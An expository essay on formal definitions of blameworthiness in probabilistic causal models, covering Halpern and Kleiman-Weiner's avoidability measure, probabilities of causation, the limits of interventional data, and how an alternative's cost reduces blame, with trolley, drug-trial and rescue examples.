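# Blameworthiness in probabilistic causal models: avoidable outcomes, costly alternatives and intention

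## Causal models, interventions and counterfactuals

A driver who runs over and kills a pedestrian may deserve a lot of blame for the death, a little, or none. Moral philosophers and lawyers have long discussed what the degree of blame depends on, mostly in ordinary prose. In a smaller literature, researchers try to define it mathematically, so that an agent's blame for a particular outcome can be calculated from a description of the situation and of what the agent believed and wanted.

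In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018), the computer scientist Joseph Halpern and the cognitive scientist Max Kleiman-Weiner divide moral responsibility into causation, blameworthiness and intention. Causation concerns whether the act brought about the outcome. Blameworthiness, in their sense, depends on how much less likely another action would have made the outcome and on what that action would have cost. Intention concerns what the agent was trying to achieve. They define blameworthiness and intention themselves and take their definition of causation from earlier work by Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl, though they note that several rival definitions would also work. They do not give a single score of responsibility, because they find it unclear how intention and blameworthiness should be combined.

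Their vocabulary differs slightly from everyday usage. Someone who diverts a danger from five people onto one may be blameworthy, in their sense, for the one death, although few people would blame the person for it. They accept that others might prefer the word "responsible" here. They compare their terms with those of the psychologist Bernard Weiner, whose "responsibility" corresponds roughly to their blameworthiness, and whose "blame" corresponds roughly to blameworthiness together with intention.

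### The trolley problem as a causal model

All three components are based on a causal model, and the trolley problem is a convenient example for building one. A runaway trolley is heading for five people who cannot get off the track in time. An agent can pull a lever to divert it to a side track, where it will kill one man. Most people think pulling the lever is reasonable.

A causal model consists of variables and of equations that say how each variable depends on the others and on outside factors. The variables that stand for outside factors are *exogenous*: nothing in the model explains their values. The rest are *endogenous*, and each has an equation. One endogenous variable, the action variable, has the agent's possible actions as its values. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe the trolley problem with an action variable A, which is 1 if the agent pulls the lever and 0 if not, and two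 outcome variables. O1 is 1 if the five people die and 0 if they live. O2 is 1 if the man on the side track dies and 0 if he lives. The equations are:

O1 = 1 − A

O2 = A

An exogenous variable V stands for whatever leads the agent to pull the lever or leave it, which adds the equation A = V. The right side of each equation determines the left, as in an assignment in a computer program. The lever's position determines whether the man dies, but saving him by some other means would not move the lever back.

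Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner consider only models without circular dependence. In these models, the endogenous variables can be ordered so that each depends only on exogenous variables and on endogenous variables earlier in the order. A *context* assigns values to all the exogenous variables. Given a context, the equations have exactly one solution, which one finds by working through the endogenous variables in order. In the context V = 0, for example, A is 0, so O1 is 1 and O2 is 0, meaning that the agent does nothing and the five die. A *world* is a complete assignment of values to the endogenous variables, such as this one. A *causal setting* is a causal model together with a context.

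From a setting, one can also work out what would have happened had something been different. This is done with an *intervention*, which sets a variable to a chosen value by replacing its equation and leaves every other equation unchanged. For example, intervening on the lever in the context V = 0 means replacing A = V with A = 1 and solving the equations again, which now gives O1 = 0 and O2 = 1.

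The notation for the result is [A←1](O1 = 0), read as "if one set A to 1, O1 would be 0". More generally, [A←a]φ means that φ would hold if one set A to a, where φ is any statement that combines claims about the values of variables with "and", "or" and "not". Such a formula is true or false in a causal setting. In the setting with V = 0, the agent does not pull the lever, but [A←1](O1 = 0) is still true because the five would have lived if the agent had pulled it.

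An intervention can also set variables other than the action. Setting A to 1 and O2 to 0 together yields a world where the trolley takes the side track and the man on it survives. No available action produces that world, but we can use such worlds to ask whether the agent intended the man's death or merely accepted it.

### Beliefs and preferences

Agents seldom know which causal setting they are in, so Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner work with an *epistemic state*, which consists of a set of causal settings, a probability distribution Pr over them, and a utility function that assigns each world a number for how good or bad it is for the agent's purposes. The settings may differ in their contexts, their equations, or both. The probabilities describe the situation before the agent acts.

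Suppose the agent thinks the lever has a 90% chance of working and a 10% chance of having been disconnected. Settings with the equations above then have a total probability of 0.9. The remaining 0.1 goes to settings of a second model, in which O1 is 1 and O2 is 0 whatever the agent does. The probability that the five die if the agent pulls the lever is the total probability of all settings in which [A←1](O1 = 1) is true, which is 0.1. If the agent leaves the lever alone, the probability that they die is 1. If each death has a utility of −1, the expected utility is 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−5) = −1.4 for pulling the lever and −5 for doing nothing.

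The *interventional probability* of φ under a, written Pr([A←a]φ), is the total probability of the settings in which φ would hold if the agent did a. If Pr matches the frequencies in some population of cases, an ideal experiment could measure this probability by assigning action a to a large random sample of the cases and counting how often φ follows.

### Two coin models

The interventional probabilities of every outcome under every action can leave out part of what the agent's choice changed, as a small example shows. Let U be the toss of a fair coin that nobody sees, A an action with two values, and H a harm. The agent's choice is independent of the coin.

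In model 1, H = U. The harm occurs if the coin shows 1, whatever the agent does.

In model 2, H = A xor U, so the harm occurs exactly when A and U have different values. A staircase lamp with a switch at each end works the same way, because flipping one switch turns the lamp on or off whatever the position of the other.

| Coin | Model 1, harm if A = 0 | Model 1, harm if A = 1 | Model 2, harm if A = 0 | Model 2, harm if A = 1 |
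|---|---|---|---|---|
| U = 0 | no | no | no | yes |
| U = 1 | yes | yes | yes | no |

Each column contains one "yes" and one "no", so the probability of harm is 0.5 under either action in either model. An experimenter can observe only the columns, because two actions can't be tried on the same toss of the coin. Each row holds the result of the toss fixed and shows whether the action makes a difference to the harm, which it never does in model 1 and always does in model 2.

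Suppose the agent did A = 1 and the harm occurred. In model 1, the coin must have shown 1, so the harm would have occurred under A = 0 too. In model 2, the coin must have shown 0, so the harm would not have occurred under A = 0. "The harm would not have occurred if the agent had acted otherwise" is a *counterfactual*, a statement about what would have happened in the same causal setting if something had been different. It is false in model 1 and true in model 2, though the two models give identical interventional probabilities.

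Emadi (2026), in *The Causal Description Gap*, uses this same pair of equations and proves that the two models give the same observations and the same result for every intervention on A, H or both. No number of such experiments can distinguish them. The missing information can exceed one bit. With m independent copies of the pair, each following either equation, there are 2^m different models with identical experimental results. Observing or setting the coin would distinguish the models, so U has to stand for factors the experimenter can neither observe nor set.

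The difference matters for blame. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gives a medical interpretation of a nearly identical pair of models, in which a patient took a treatment and died. In one model the patient would have died anyway, and in the other the patient would have lived without the treatment. A perfect randomised trial would find in both cases that the treatment has no effect on the chance of survival, so the trial alone cannot establish whether the treatment is to blame for this death.

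How far beyond depends on the numbers. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, study the "probability of necessity", PN, which is the probability that the harm would not have occurred without the act, given that both did occur. It is 0 in model 1 and 1 in model 2. Let p1 be the probability of harm with the act and p0 the probability without it, and suppose that no hidden factor influences both the agent's choice and the harm. Then the data confine PN to the range

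max(0, p1 − p0) / p1 ≤ PN ≤ min(p1, 1 − p0) / p1.

With p1 = p0 = 0.5 this range runs from 0 to 1, so the experiment gives no information about PN, and the two coin models are at its two ends. If an act raises the probability of harm from 0.2 to 0.8, the lower limit is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. This means that in at least three quarters of the cases where the act and the harm both occur, the harm would not have occurred without the act. Tian and Pearl point out that courts have often treated a more than doubled risk as a criterion of legal responsibility. The lower limit supports this practice, because PN exceeds one half whenever p1 is more than twice p0.

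If the act never prevents a harm that would otherwise have occurred, an assumption Tian and Pearl call monotonicity, then under the same conditions PN equals its lower limit. Model 1 satisfies this assumption, but Model 2 violates it because choosing A = 1 averts the harm when the coin shows 1. Data can sometimes refute monotonicity, for instance by showing that the act lowers the overall probability of harm. Data cannot in general establish it, however, because the two coin models fit the same experiments and only one of them is monotonic.

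Observing free choices can sometimes help distinguish hypotheses that experiments alone cannot. Mueller and Pearl (2022), in *Personalized Decision Making*, imagine a drug trial in which 10% of patients die with the drug and 10% without it. The drug might make no difference to anyone's survival, or it might save a tenth of the patients and kill another tenth. Suppose a survey of the same population, with patients free to take or refuse the drug, finds that everybody survives. That rules out the first hypothesis, under which a tenth would die whatever they chose. The argument assumes that people respond to the drug in the same way inside and outside the trial. It also works only if their choices carry information about how they would respond. In the coin models, the agent's choice is independent of the coin, so observing free choices adds nothing to the experiments.

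Experiments can determine the counterfactuals in some situations, such as the original trolley model. There the five are certain to die if the agent does nothing and certain to live if the agent pulls the lever, so no hidden factor affects whether they die. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, show that for two actions and a binary outcome, experimental data alone determine the joint distribution of the outcomes under the two actions exactly when the outcome is certain under at least one of them. They regard such certainty as most unusual in practice. Bareinboim and colleagues similarly prove that, in a precise mathematical sense, almost every causal model leaves some counterfactual undetermined even when the result of every intervention is known.

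Thought experiments in moral philosophy are unrepresentative in this respect because they often stipulate what each action would lead to. A definition tested only on the trolley problem and similar cases may therefore appear to need only interventions when it also needs counterfactuals.

### The intervention test

The coin models suggest a test for any clause in a definition of blame, causation or intention. The test compares pairs of epistemic states that have the same utility function and agree on the results of every intervention, including the empty intervention, which leaves everything alone. If the clause must have the same value in both states of every such pair, knowing the effects of interventions is enough to apply it. If its value differs within some pair, the clause needs counterfactuals. The following sections apply this *intervention test* to each definition, often using the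 two coin models as the pair.

The test adapts a question that Bareinboim and colleagues ask about whole models, which is whether two models that agree on all interventional probabilities must also agree on all counterfactual ones. Their answer is almost always no, but that does not settle whether a particular clause passes the test. A clause that uses only interventional probabilities passes, however many other counterfactuals those probabilities leave undetermined.

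Wu and Wang (2026), in *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy*, offer a working rule for telling interventional quantities from counterfactual ones. A quantity is interventional if it depends only on the separate distributions of the outcome under each action, and counterfactual if it depends on the joint distribution of the outcomes under different actions. The average effect of a treatment is therefore interventional, while the share of patients whom the treatment harms is counterfactual. Interventional quantities require only the columns of the table above, but counterfactual ones require the rows.

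A clause can sound counterfactual and still pass the intervention test. One example is the probability that those who chose A = 1 would have suffered the harm under A = 0, though Wu and Wang note that conventions for classifying such quantities differ. If the agent has only two actions, experiment and observation together determine this probability. An experiment gives the overall probability of harm under A = 0, which is a weighted average of the observed rate of harm among those who chose A = 0 and the unknown probability for those who chose A = 1. The unknown probability can then be calculated with simple arithmetic.

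The definitions of cost and intention both use *nested counterfactuals*, which give one variable the value it would have under one action while other variables behave as they would under another. In the trolley model, one might keep A at 0 but give O2 the value it would have had if the agent had pulled the lever. Then nobody touches the lever, the five die, and the man on the side track dies as well. The nesting causes no difficulty here because pulling the lever would make O2 equal 1 in every context, so an experimenter could set it to 1. Where the value varies with hidden factors, the experimenter would have to know, case by case, what the other action would have led to. Bareinboim and colleagues show that one can rewrite every nested counterfactual in terms of ordinary ones, so nesting does not add a level of difficulty beyond that of ordinary counterfactuals.

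Whether a clause passes the test matters partly because not everyone accepts counterfactuals. The statisticians Dawid and Senn argue that counterfactuals are of no use in making decisions. If a patient has a 49% chance of recovery with a treatment and a 21% chance without it, the doctor should treat, and treating all such patients produces more recoveries than any other policy based on the same information. Mueller and Pearl disagree. They suggest that a patient who wants a drug for temporary pain relief would happily take one that doesn't affect anyone's survival, but would hesitate over one that saves some patients and kills others, even though the patient's chance of dying is 10% with or without either drug. Only someone who cares about what would have happened, as well as what does happen, has a reason to treat the two drugs differently.

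Dawid and Senn also object, more deeply, that it makes sense to regard the outcome of an untaken action as real only if the present state of the world and the laws of physics determine the whole future, and that even then nobody has the information needed to use it. A causal setting assumes this kind of determinacy, since it settles everything that would happen under every action. However, their case against counterfactuals is about making choices, and people who assign blame are often looking back at a choice already made. A patient's relatives may reasonably ask whether this death would have happened anyway, even if the doctor had no use for the answer beforehand. The objection does show that some clauses need stronger assumptions than others. Someone who shares Dawid and Senn's doubts can still accept a clause that passes the intervention test, reading it as a statement about probabilities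 that experiments could measure. Accepting a clause that fails the test requires a belief about the particular case that, as with the coin models, perhaps no experiment could support.

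## How much the agent could have changed the probability of the outcome

Blameworthiness, in the sense of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, starts from the difference that the agent's choice made to the probability of the outcome. Let a be the action the agent took, a' an alternative and φ the outcome. They define

δ(a, a', φ) = max(0, Pr([A←a]φ) − Pr([A←a']φ)).

Both terms are interventional probabilities of φ, one for each action, computed from the same epistemic state. We can call δ the *avoidability* of the outcome relative to a'. It runs from 0, when the alternative would not have made the outcome less likely, to 1, when the action makes the outcome certain and the alternative rules it out. If an agent believes the trolley lever has a 90% chance of working and doesn't pull it, δ = 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 for the deaths of the five.

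Each alternative has its own δ. Suppose the harm has a probability of 0.5 under the action taken, 0.2 under one alternative and 0.9 under another. Then δ is 0.3 relative to the first alternative and 0 relative to the second. If all the actions cost the same, the degree of blameworthiness is the largest δ, here 0.3, which is the difference in the probability of harm between the action taken and the safest one. If the agent chose the safest action, δ is 0 relative to every alternative.

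Without the cut-off at zero, that careful agent would get a negative score for the harm, a kind of credit for passing over worse options. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner handle credit separately because δ doesn't distinguish good outcomes from bad ones. If Bob could have shot Tom but does nothing, and Tom lives, then δ for Tom's survival is 1, yet it would be odd to praise Bob for this. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure of praise therefore compares the action only with a default, typically doing nothing, and applies only to outcomes the agent intended.

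### One outcome at a time

The formula concerns a single outcome φ, so the advantages an alternative action has in other respects do not affect δ. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner illustrate this with six people in danger. If the agent does not pull a lever, all six die. If the agent pulls it, five still die, but the sixth dies with probability 0.2. The table gives δ for not pulling the lever, under several descriptions of the outcome.

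| Outcome φ | Probability if the agent does not pull | Probability if the agent pulls | δ for not pulling |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first five die | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The sixth person dies | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| All six die | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| At least one person dies | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Exactly five people die | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |

An agent who leaves the lever alone is not blameworthy for the five deaths, because they would have happened whatever the agent did, but is blameworthy to some degree for the sixth. A general verdict that the agent acted badly would not make this distinction. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner compare their approach to that of a prosecutor, who must decide which outcomes to charge a defendant with.

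The last row shows that the outcome needs to be described carefully. An agent who pulls the lever has δ = 0.8 for the outcome "exactly five people die", only because the sixth person will probably survive. Describing the outcome as "at least five people die", or as the death of a named person, avoids this odd result.

### Two separate probabilities

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say the key to defining blameworthiness is evaluating counterfactuals such as "the outcome would have occurred if the agent had done a' rather than a". However, their formula adds up the probabilities of the settings in which φ follows a, does the same for a', and subtracts one total from the other. The result does not depend on whether the same settings contribute to both totals.

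Avoidability uses only interventional probabilities, so it passes the intervention test. In the two coin models, both totals are 0.5, so δ is 0 in each, even though the agent's choice never affects the harm in one model and always does in the other.

Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, observes that, apart from the adjustment for cost, this quantity is the ordinary causal effect, also known as the Eells measure of causal strength, restricted to positive values. Epidemiologists call the same subtraction the risk difference, and Dawid and Senn would use it to choose treatments.

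Because δ is a difference and not a ratio, an act that raises a risk from 0.01 to 0.02 has the same δ as one that raises it from 0.50 to 0.51. The two acts differ in the lower limit on the probability of necessity, which is the probability that a harm that followed the act would not have occurred without it. If no hidden factor influences both the choice and the harm, this limit is 0.5 for the first act and only about 0.02 for the second.

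### The probability that the act makes the difference

A different measure is the probability that the harm would occur if the agent did a *and* would not occur if the agent did a'. Tian and Pearl call this the "probability of necessity and sufficiency" (PNS), because in such cases the act is enough to bring about the harm and the harm would not occur without it. Both conditions must hold in the same causal setting, so PNS is a counterfactual quantity. Unlike the probability of necessity, it does not assume that the act or the harm has already occurred.

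Let p be the probability of harm under a, and q the probability under a'. Every causal setting falls into one of the table's four cells, and the letter in each cell is the total probability of the settings there.

| | No harm under a' | Harm under a' | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harm under a** | n | b | p |
| **No harm under a** | z | v | 1 − p |
| **Total** | 1 − q | q | 1 |

PNS is n. The opposite corner, v, is the probability that the act prevents a harm which the alternative would have brought. Experiments determine the totals but not the cells. Since p = n + b and q = v + b, subtracting gives

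p − q = n − v.

Neither n nor v can be negative, so n is at least p − q and at least 0. It is also part of the total p and part of the total 1 − q, so it can't exceed either. Hence

max(0, p − q) ≤ PNS ≤ min(p, 1 − q).

Tian and Pearl prove that experiments alone cannot narrow this range further. Its width is the smallest of p, q, 1 − p and 1 − q.

With p = 0.9 and q = 0.3, PNS lies between 0.6 and 0.7. With p = q = 0.5, as in the coin models, it lies between 0 and 0.5. PNS is 0 in Model 1 and 0.5 in Model 2, where the harm occurs only under A = 1 in half of the tosses. PNS therefore fails the intervention test, since it differs between two models with the same p and q.

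The lower limit is the same expression as δ, so avoidability is the smallest probability of making the difference that is compatible with the experimental results. The two measures agree under monotonicity, which epidemiologists call "no prevention", because v is then 0 and, by the equation p − q = n − v, PNS equals p − q, which is δ. In the six-person example, the sixth person is certain to die if the agent does nothing, so pulling the lever cannot cause a death that would not have happened anyway. Both measures are therefore 0.8, and the example is no reason to prefer one over the other.

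In real data, δ can be much smaller than the share of people who would suffer the outcome only if the agent acts. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) cites a lung cancer trial, KEYNOTE-189, in which severe adverse events occurred in 67.2% of patients who received the drug pembrolizumab with chemotherapy and in 65.8% of the placebo group. If these rates are the true probabilities, δ for giving the drug is 0.014. The share of patients who would have a severe adverse event with the drug but not without it could be anything from 1.4% to 34.2%.

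### What further data and assumptions buy

Monotonicity, the assumption that the act never prevents the harm, reduces the range for PNS to a single number. *Bounds and Identification of Joint Probabilities of Potential Outcomes and Observed Variables* (2026) describes it as natural and reasonable in a wide range of empirical studies. Tian and Pearl give a partial check on it. If monotonicity holds, the rate of harm among people who choose freely must lie between q, the rate when a' is imposed, and p, the rate when a is imposed. Anyone who would suffer the harm under a' would also suffer it under a, so free choice cannot bring the rate below q. By the same reasoning, it cannot push the rate above p.

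In *Probabilities of Causation: Role of Observational Data*, Li and Pearl describe a hypothetical trial in which 47% of vaccinated people and 52% of unvaccinated people become infected. An official who withholds the vaccine then has δ = 0.05 for a given person's infection, and the trial alone puts PNS between 0.05 and 0.52. The example also includes a survey of people who chose for themselves whether to be vaccinated, 80% of whom caught the virus. Monotonicity would require this rate to be between 47% and 52%, so the check fails and monotonicity is false. Combined with the trial results, the survey data on infections and vaccination choices narrow PNS to between 0.33 and 0.41.

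Li and Pearl conclude that the vaccine is effective, because at least a third of people would avoid infection only if vaccinated. But n − v is still 0.05, so between 28% and 36% of people would be infected only if vaccinated. δ is low because the official's decision affects two large and nearly equal groups in opposite ways.

Combining a trial with a survey requires the two to cover the same kind of people, and Dawid and Senn think this is seldom plausible. They point to TARGET, an osteoarthritis study with two sub-studies that followed nearly identical protocols. The two groups of patients differed in important ways at the start, and even those taking the same drug, lumiracoxib, had different outcomes. A trial and a survey are likely to differ more than these two sub-studies did.

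Information about the people involved can also narrow the range. One can calculate the limits separately for each group, such as younger and older patients, and then average them. In *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams*, Xie and Li (2026) generated 1,000 artificial populations for each of several causal structures. The average width of the range fell from 0.214 to 0.162 with one recorded characteristic and from 0.397 to 0.317 with six, so much of the uncertainty remained.

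A weaker assumption than monotonicity is that people who would suffer the harm under one action are at least as likely as other people to suffer it under the alternative action. *Probabilities of Causation for Continuous Outcomes* (2026) reports that assuming this positive dependence can narrow the limits substantially for outcomes measured on a scale. For a harm that either occurs or doesn't, the assumption means that cell b is at least p × q, so PNS is at most p(1 − q). In the example with 0.9 and 0.3, the upper limit falls from 0.7 to 0.63. In the coin case it falls from 0.5 to 0.25, which excludes model 2.

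All of this assumes that hidden factors determine what each action would lead to. In *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Watson and Beckers (2026) instead let chance remain even when every hidden factor is fixed. Monotonicity is then hard to believe, because it requires that in every state of the hidden factors, the harm is either certain under the act or impossible under the alternative. They replace it with *stochastic monotonicity*, which requires that the act does not lower the chance of the harm in any hidden state.

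Under this weaker condition, p − q is again only a lower limit on PNS. In one hidden state, the chance of harm might be 0.6 with the act and 0.5 without it. In their models the two possible outcomes are independent once the hidden state is fixed, so the probability of harm with the act and no harm without it is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, three times the difference in the chances. If the harm were a pure 50% chance with or without the act, the act would have a PNS of 0.25 even though it had no effect, while its δ would be 0, as in both coin models. So PNS, unlike δ, depends on whether the world is deterministic underneath.

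Watson and Beckers apply their results to the imagined trial in which 49% of patients recover with treatment and 21% without. A doctor who withholds the treatment has δ = 0.28 for the patient's failure to recover. To the trial they add an invented survey, and calculate how many patients the decision could affect in each direction:

| Data and assumptions | Patients who recover only if treated (PNS for withholding) | Patients who recover only if untreated |
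|---|---|---|
| Trial only | 28% to 49% | 0% to 21% |
| Trial and survey | 28% to 44% | 0% to 16% |
| Trial, survey and stochastic monotonicity | 28% to 39.5% | 0% to 11.5% |
| Trial, survey and monotonicity | 28% | 0% |

A third action adds only one more subtraction to the calculation of δ, but it adds more combinations of outcomes to consider when estimating probabilities of causation. *Identification of Probabilities of Causation* (Shu, Wang and Li, 2025) uses invented data on three treatments to estimate the share of patients who would do well on the first, badly on the second and moderately on the third. Trial and survey data together put that share between 50.9% and 58.8%, which makes these patients a majority. An earlier method could not establish this because its lower limit was 42.8%.

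### Equal odds and different victims

The gap between δ and PNS leads to the objection that an act can leave the probability of harm unchanged and still affect who is harmed, as Mueller and Pearl's two drugs suggested. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) describe two treatments with the same overall effect on recovery. Only the second ever kills a patient who would have recovered without treatment, and they regard it as more harmful. Yet a doctor who gives it instead of the first has δ = 0 for the patient's death.

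The objection applies only if hidden factors determine who is harmed, so that each person faces the same odds under either action. It does not apply when the agent knows who the victims would be. An agent who diverts the trolley, for example, changes who dies and has δ = 1 for the death of the man on the side track.

Defenders of δ can reply that a judgement made before acting should rest on those odds. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe their notion of blameworthiness as "purely prospective", based on what the agent believed beforehand. Dawid and Senn show what can go wrong otherwise. Survey data establish that 49% of the men in the imagined trial would recover only if treated and 21% only if untreated. A doctor who wants to avoid harm might treat them only if the first figure is more than three times the second. Since 49 is less than 63, this doctor would treat none of them, and 21% would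 recover instead of 49%. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023) make the general point in *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* that, where the outcome is death, policies based on counterfactual harm generally lead to more deaths.

This is a strong argument against letting counterfactual harm outweigh better odds. It has less force against the case of Richens and colleagues, where the odds are equal and preferring the first treatment would not lead to more deaths. The only part of the reply that still applies there is that the doctor could not have given any patient a better chance. Some people will still think that the doctor should have cared about the difference. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's framework cannot directly express that concern, because it assigns utilities to worlds, and a world includes only what happens. A death that the treatment caused and a death that would have happened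 anyway can belong to the same world, unless the modeller adds a variable for the type of patient.

The objection is also much weaker if the agent could have found out who was at risk. In Dawid and Senn's example, the men who want the treatment never recover without it, and the men who don't want it never recover with it. Men in either group have a 70% chance of recovery if their preference is followed. A doctor who treats every man without asking has δ = 0 relative to treating none, because 51% fail to recover instead of 79%. If the doctor could have asked each man and followed his preference, only 30% would have failed to recover. Relative to that alternative, treating without asking has δ = 0.51 − 0.30 = 0.21, which is the share of men whom the treatment harms.

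## What the alternative would have cost

Suppose Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, and he did nothing. Tom was certain to die if Bob did nothing and certain to live if Bob made the sacrifice, so δ for Tom's death is 1. Yet we do not usually blame people for declining to die for someone else. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner conclude from this example that blame also depends on what the alternative would have cost the agent. The cost may be time, mental effort, distress, danger or, as in Bob's case, death.

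### The cost of an action

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner assign utilities to whole worlds rather than to single variables, so the utilities do not directly give the cost of an action. They therefore designate some outcome variables as *cost variables*, which describe features of an action, such as whether it is dangerous or upsetting. To find the cost of action a in a causal setting, one works out what values the cost variables would have if the agent did a, then sets them to those values by intervention. The action variable keeps its actual value, as does everything the cost variables do not influence. The cost is the amount by which this intervention lowers the utility.

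Let w be the world that actually results in a setting, and w(a) the world that results when one sets the cost variables to their values under a. The expected cost is then a sum over all the settings the agent considers possible:

c(a) = Σ Pr(setting) × (u(w) − u(w(a))).

In Bob's case, let A be 1 if he gives up his life and 0 if he does nothing. Bob dies if A = 1, and Tom dies if A = 0. Suppose Bob's utility function assigns −100 to his own death and −20 to Tom's. Bob does nothing, so the actual world has a utility of −20. The only cost variable is Bob's death. Changing only this variable to 1 gives a world in which both men die, with a utility of −120, so the sacrifice costs 100. No available action leads to this world, but it separates the burden on Bob from the benefit to Tom. Doing nothing costs 0 because it leaves the cost variable at its actual value. If saving Tom involved only a 10%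 risk of death, the expected cost would be 10.

The cost variables must meet two conditions. First, in every setting, giving them the values they would have under any action must not raise the utility. Second, leaving some of them out must not increase the cost, so each variable has to be a cost rather than a benefit.

Read literally, the condition that the utility must not rise can hold only in settings where the agent's actual choice is the least burdensome one. If Bob in fact gives up his life, for example, giving the cost variable its value under inaction brings him back to life and raises the utility by 100. This restriction matters little, because the blame formula uses the difference between the costs of two actions, and the utility of the actual world cancels out of that difference.

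### The full formula

Let a be the action taken and a' an alternative. The degree of blameworthiness of a for the outcome φ, relative to a', is

db(a, a', φ) = δ(a, a', φ) × (N − max(c(a') − c(a), 0)) / N.

The *cost weight* N must be larger than the cost of every available action. As N grows, the cost matters less and the score approaches δ. The overall degree of blameworthiness for φ is the highest score for any alternative.

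For Bob, δ is 1 and the extra cost of the alternative is 100, so his score depends only on N:

| Cost weight N | Calculation | Bob's blameworthiness for Tom's death |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 1 / 101 | about 0.01 |
| 200 | 100 / 200 | 0.5 |
| 1000 | 900 / 1000 | 0.9 |

An agent with several alternatives may be blameworthy mainly for neglecting a low-cost one. Suppose a swimmer will certainly drown if a bystander does nothing. Throwing a rope has no extra cost and gives the swimmer a 0.4 chance of survival. Swimming out would certainly save the swimmer, at an extra cost of 80. With N = 100, the rope gives a score of 0.4 and swimming out gives 1 × 20/100 = 0.2. The bystander's degree of blameworthiness is the higher score, 0.4, for not throwing the rope. Swimming out has the higher score only if N is above about 133.

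A bystander who throws the rope and sees the swimmer drown anyway is still slightly blameworthy. Swimming out would have lowered the probability of death by 0.6, and multiplying this by 0.2 to account for cost gives a score of 0.12.

If the alternative costs no more than what the agent did, the fraction is 1 and the score is δ. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner let the cost of a good act increase the praise for it, but their formula never raises blame above δ for someone who took great trouble to do harm. Hartford (2022), in *Difficulty & quality of will*, describes a wife who rents a car and drives halfway across the country to have an affair, despite her fear of the roads. Her partner would rightly think worse of her for going to such trouble.

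### Choosing the cost weight

Nothing in a causal model determines N. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call the right reduction for cost "somewhat subjective" and expect N to vary with the situation. In *Deep Tractable Probabilistic Models for Moral Responsibility*, Hammond and Belle (2018) present a program that computes the scores from data. They scale utilities from 0 to 1 and set N to 1 in two applications. In a third, they set it 10% above the smallest value their version of the formula allows. These settings work for a program, but they leave open the moral question of how much sacrifice should excuse someone.

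Because N must exceed every cost, adding an option that would not help Tom can, oddly, raise Bob's score. With N = 101, Bob's score for not giving up his life is about 0.01. If he also had a useless option that would cost him 10,000, N would have to be above 10,000 and his score would rise to at least 0.99, even though his choice between dying and letting Tom die would be the same.

The same requirement means the reduction never reaches 100%, so Bob always remains a little blameworthy. Some philosophers would excuse him entirely. Hartford follows Gideon Rosen in distinguishing basic decency from full moral decency, which would require doing the right thing whatever the personal sacrifice. People who save themselves instead of others may care enough about those others to meet the standard of basic decency, in which case they are not blameworthy.

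Both problems would disappear if N could be any positive number and the reduction stopped at 100%. N would then be the sacrifice at which blame disappears. *Ethical Dilemmas in Strategic Games*, by Naumov and Yew (2021), sets a sharper limit by giving each agent a maximum acceptable sacrifice and leaving out any action that exceeds it. An action that someone rejects on absolute moral grounds can have an infinite cost, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula doesn't permit because N has to exceed the cost. If blame worked this way with a limit of 50, an alternative costing 51 would excuse the agent completely, while one costing 49 wouldn't reduce the blame at all. A gradual reduction seems closer to how people usually talk about sacrifice.

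N must also reflect what the agent owes the victim. Hartford discusses the film *Force Majeure*, in which Tomas flees an avalanche and leaves his wife and two young children behind. His wife can resent this, but she could not fairly expect a waiter at the restaurant to risk his life for her. If both men face the same danger and could have made the same difference, δ and the extra cost are the same for both, so the formula can distinguish them only through N. With an extra cost of 100, N = 101 gives the waiter a score of about 0.01, and N = 1000 gives Tomas 0.9. Some jobs also call for a higher N. Hartford mentions the police officer who waited outside during a school shooting in Florida and the captain who left the *Costa Concordia* in a lifeboat while many people were still on board. In such cases, someone must judge what the agent's duty was before choosing N.

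### Sacrifice, effort and concern

The idea that sacrifice reduces blame is older than the formula. In *The Limits of Morality*, Shelly Kagan suggests that the more an agent would have to sacrifice to prevent something, the less we should blame them for not preventing it. Dana Nelkin has argued that sacrifice affects the degree of both blame and praise.

Nelkin also considers a possible explanation, which Hartford takes up, that difficulty is evidence of how strong a person's moral concern is. Two people may do good with the same degree of concern, one easily and one with difficulty, but only the difficulty lets others see how strong the concern is. An observer who could see people's motives directly would have less need of this evidence. Another possible explanation is that difficulty changes how much concern an act can express. Hartford does not choose between the two, but argues that on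 either one, sacrifice or effort reduces blame only to the extent that it casts doubt on the charge that the agent cared too little.

*The importance of epistemic intentions in ascription of responsibility*, a psychological study, applies similar reasoning to ignorance. Someone who could easily have checked whether an act would hurt others, but chose not to, shows little concern for them. If checking would have taken a lot of time and effort, failing to check is not good evidence of indifference.

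Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula instead reduces blame for cost whatever the agent's motive was. Suppose two people promise to attend a friend's recital but stay at home, and both blame a snowstorm. Only one of them would have gone in good weather. If the journey through the snow would have been equally unpleasant for both, the formula gives them the same score. On Hartford's view, the person who would have stayed at home anyway is more blameworthy, since the storm made no difference to the decision. One can defend the formula as a measure of what it was fair to demand of each person, but it is then only part of an account of blame, because motive has to be judged separately.

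The formula separates two kinds of difficulty that ordinary language often doesn't distinguish. Hartford reports an example by the philosopher von Kriegstein, in which a terminally ill boy asks his father to chop down a tree and build a bonfire with the wood, and asks his mother to hit two home runs in her softball game. Neither wish comes true. Von Kriegstein thinks that the mother's difficulty reduces her responsibility and the father's does not. The father could have done what his son asked by working hard, so his δ is close to 1 and his difficulty counts as a cost. The mother, if she tried her best, had no action that would have made success more likely, so her δ is 0 and her blame needs no reduction for cost.

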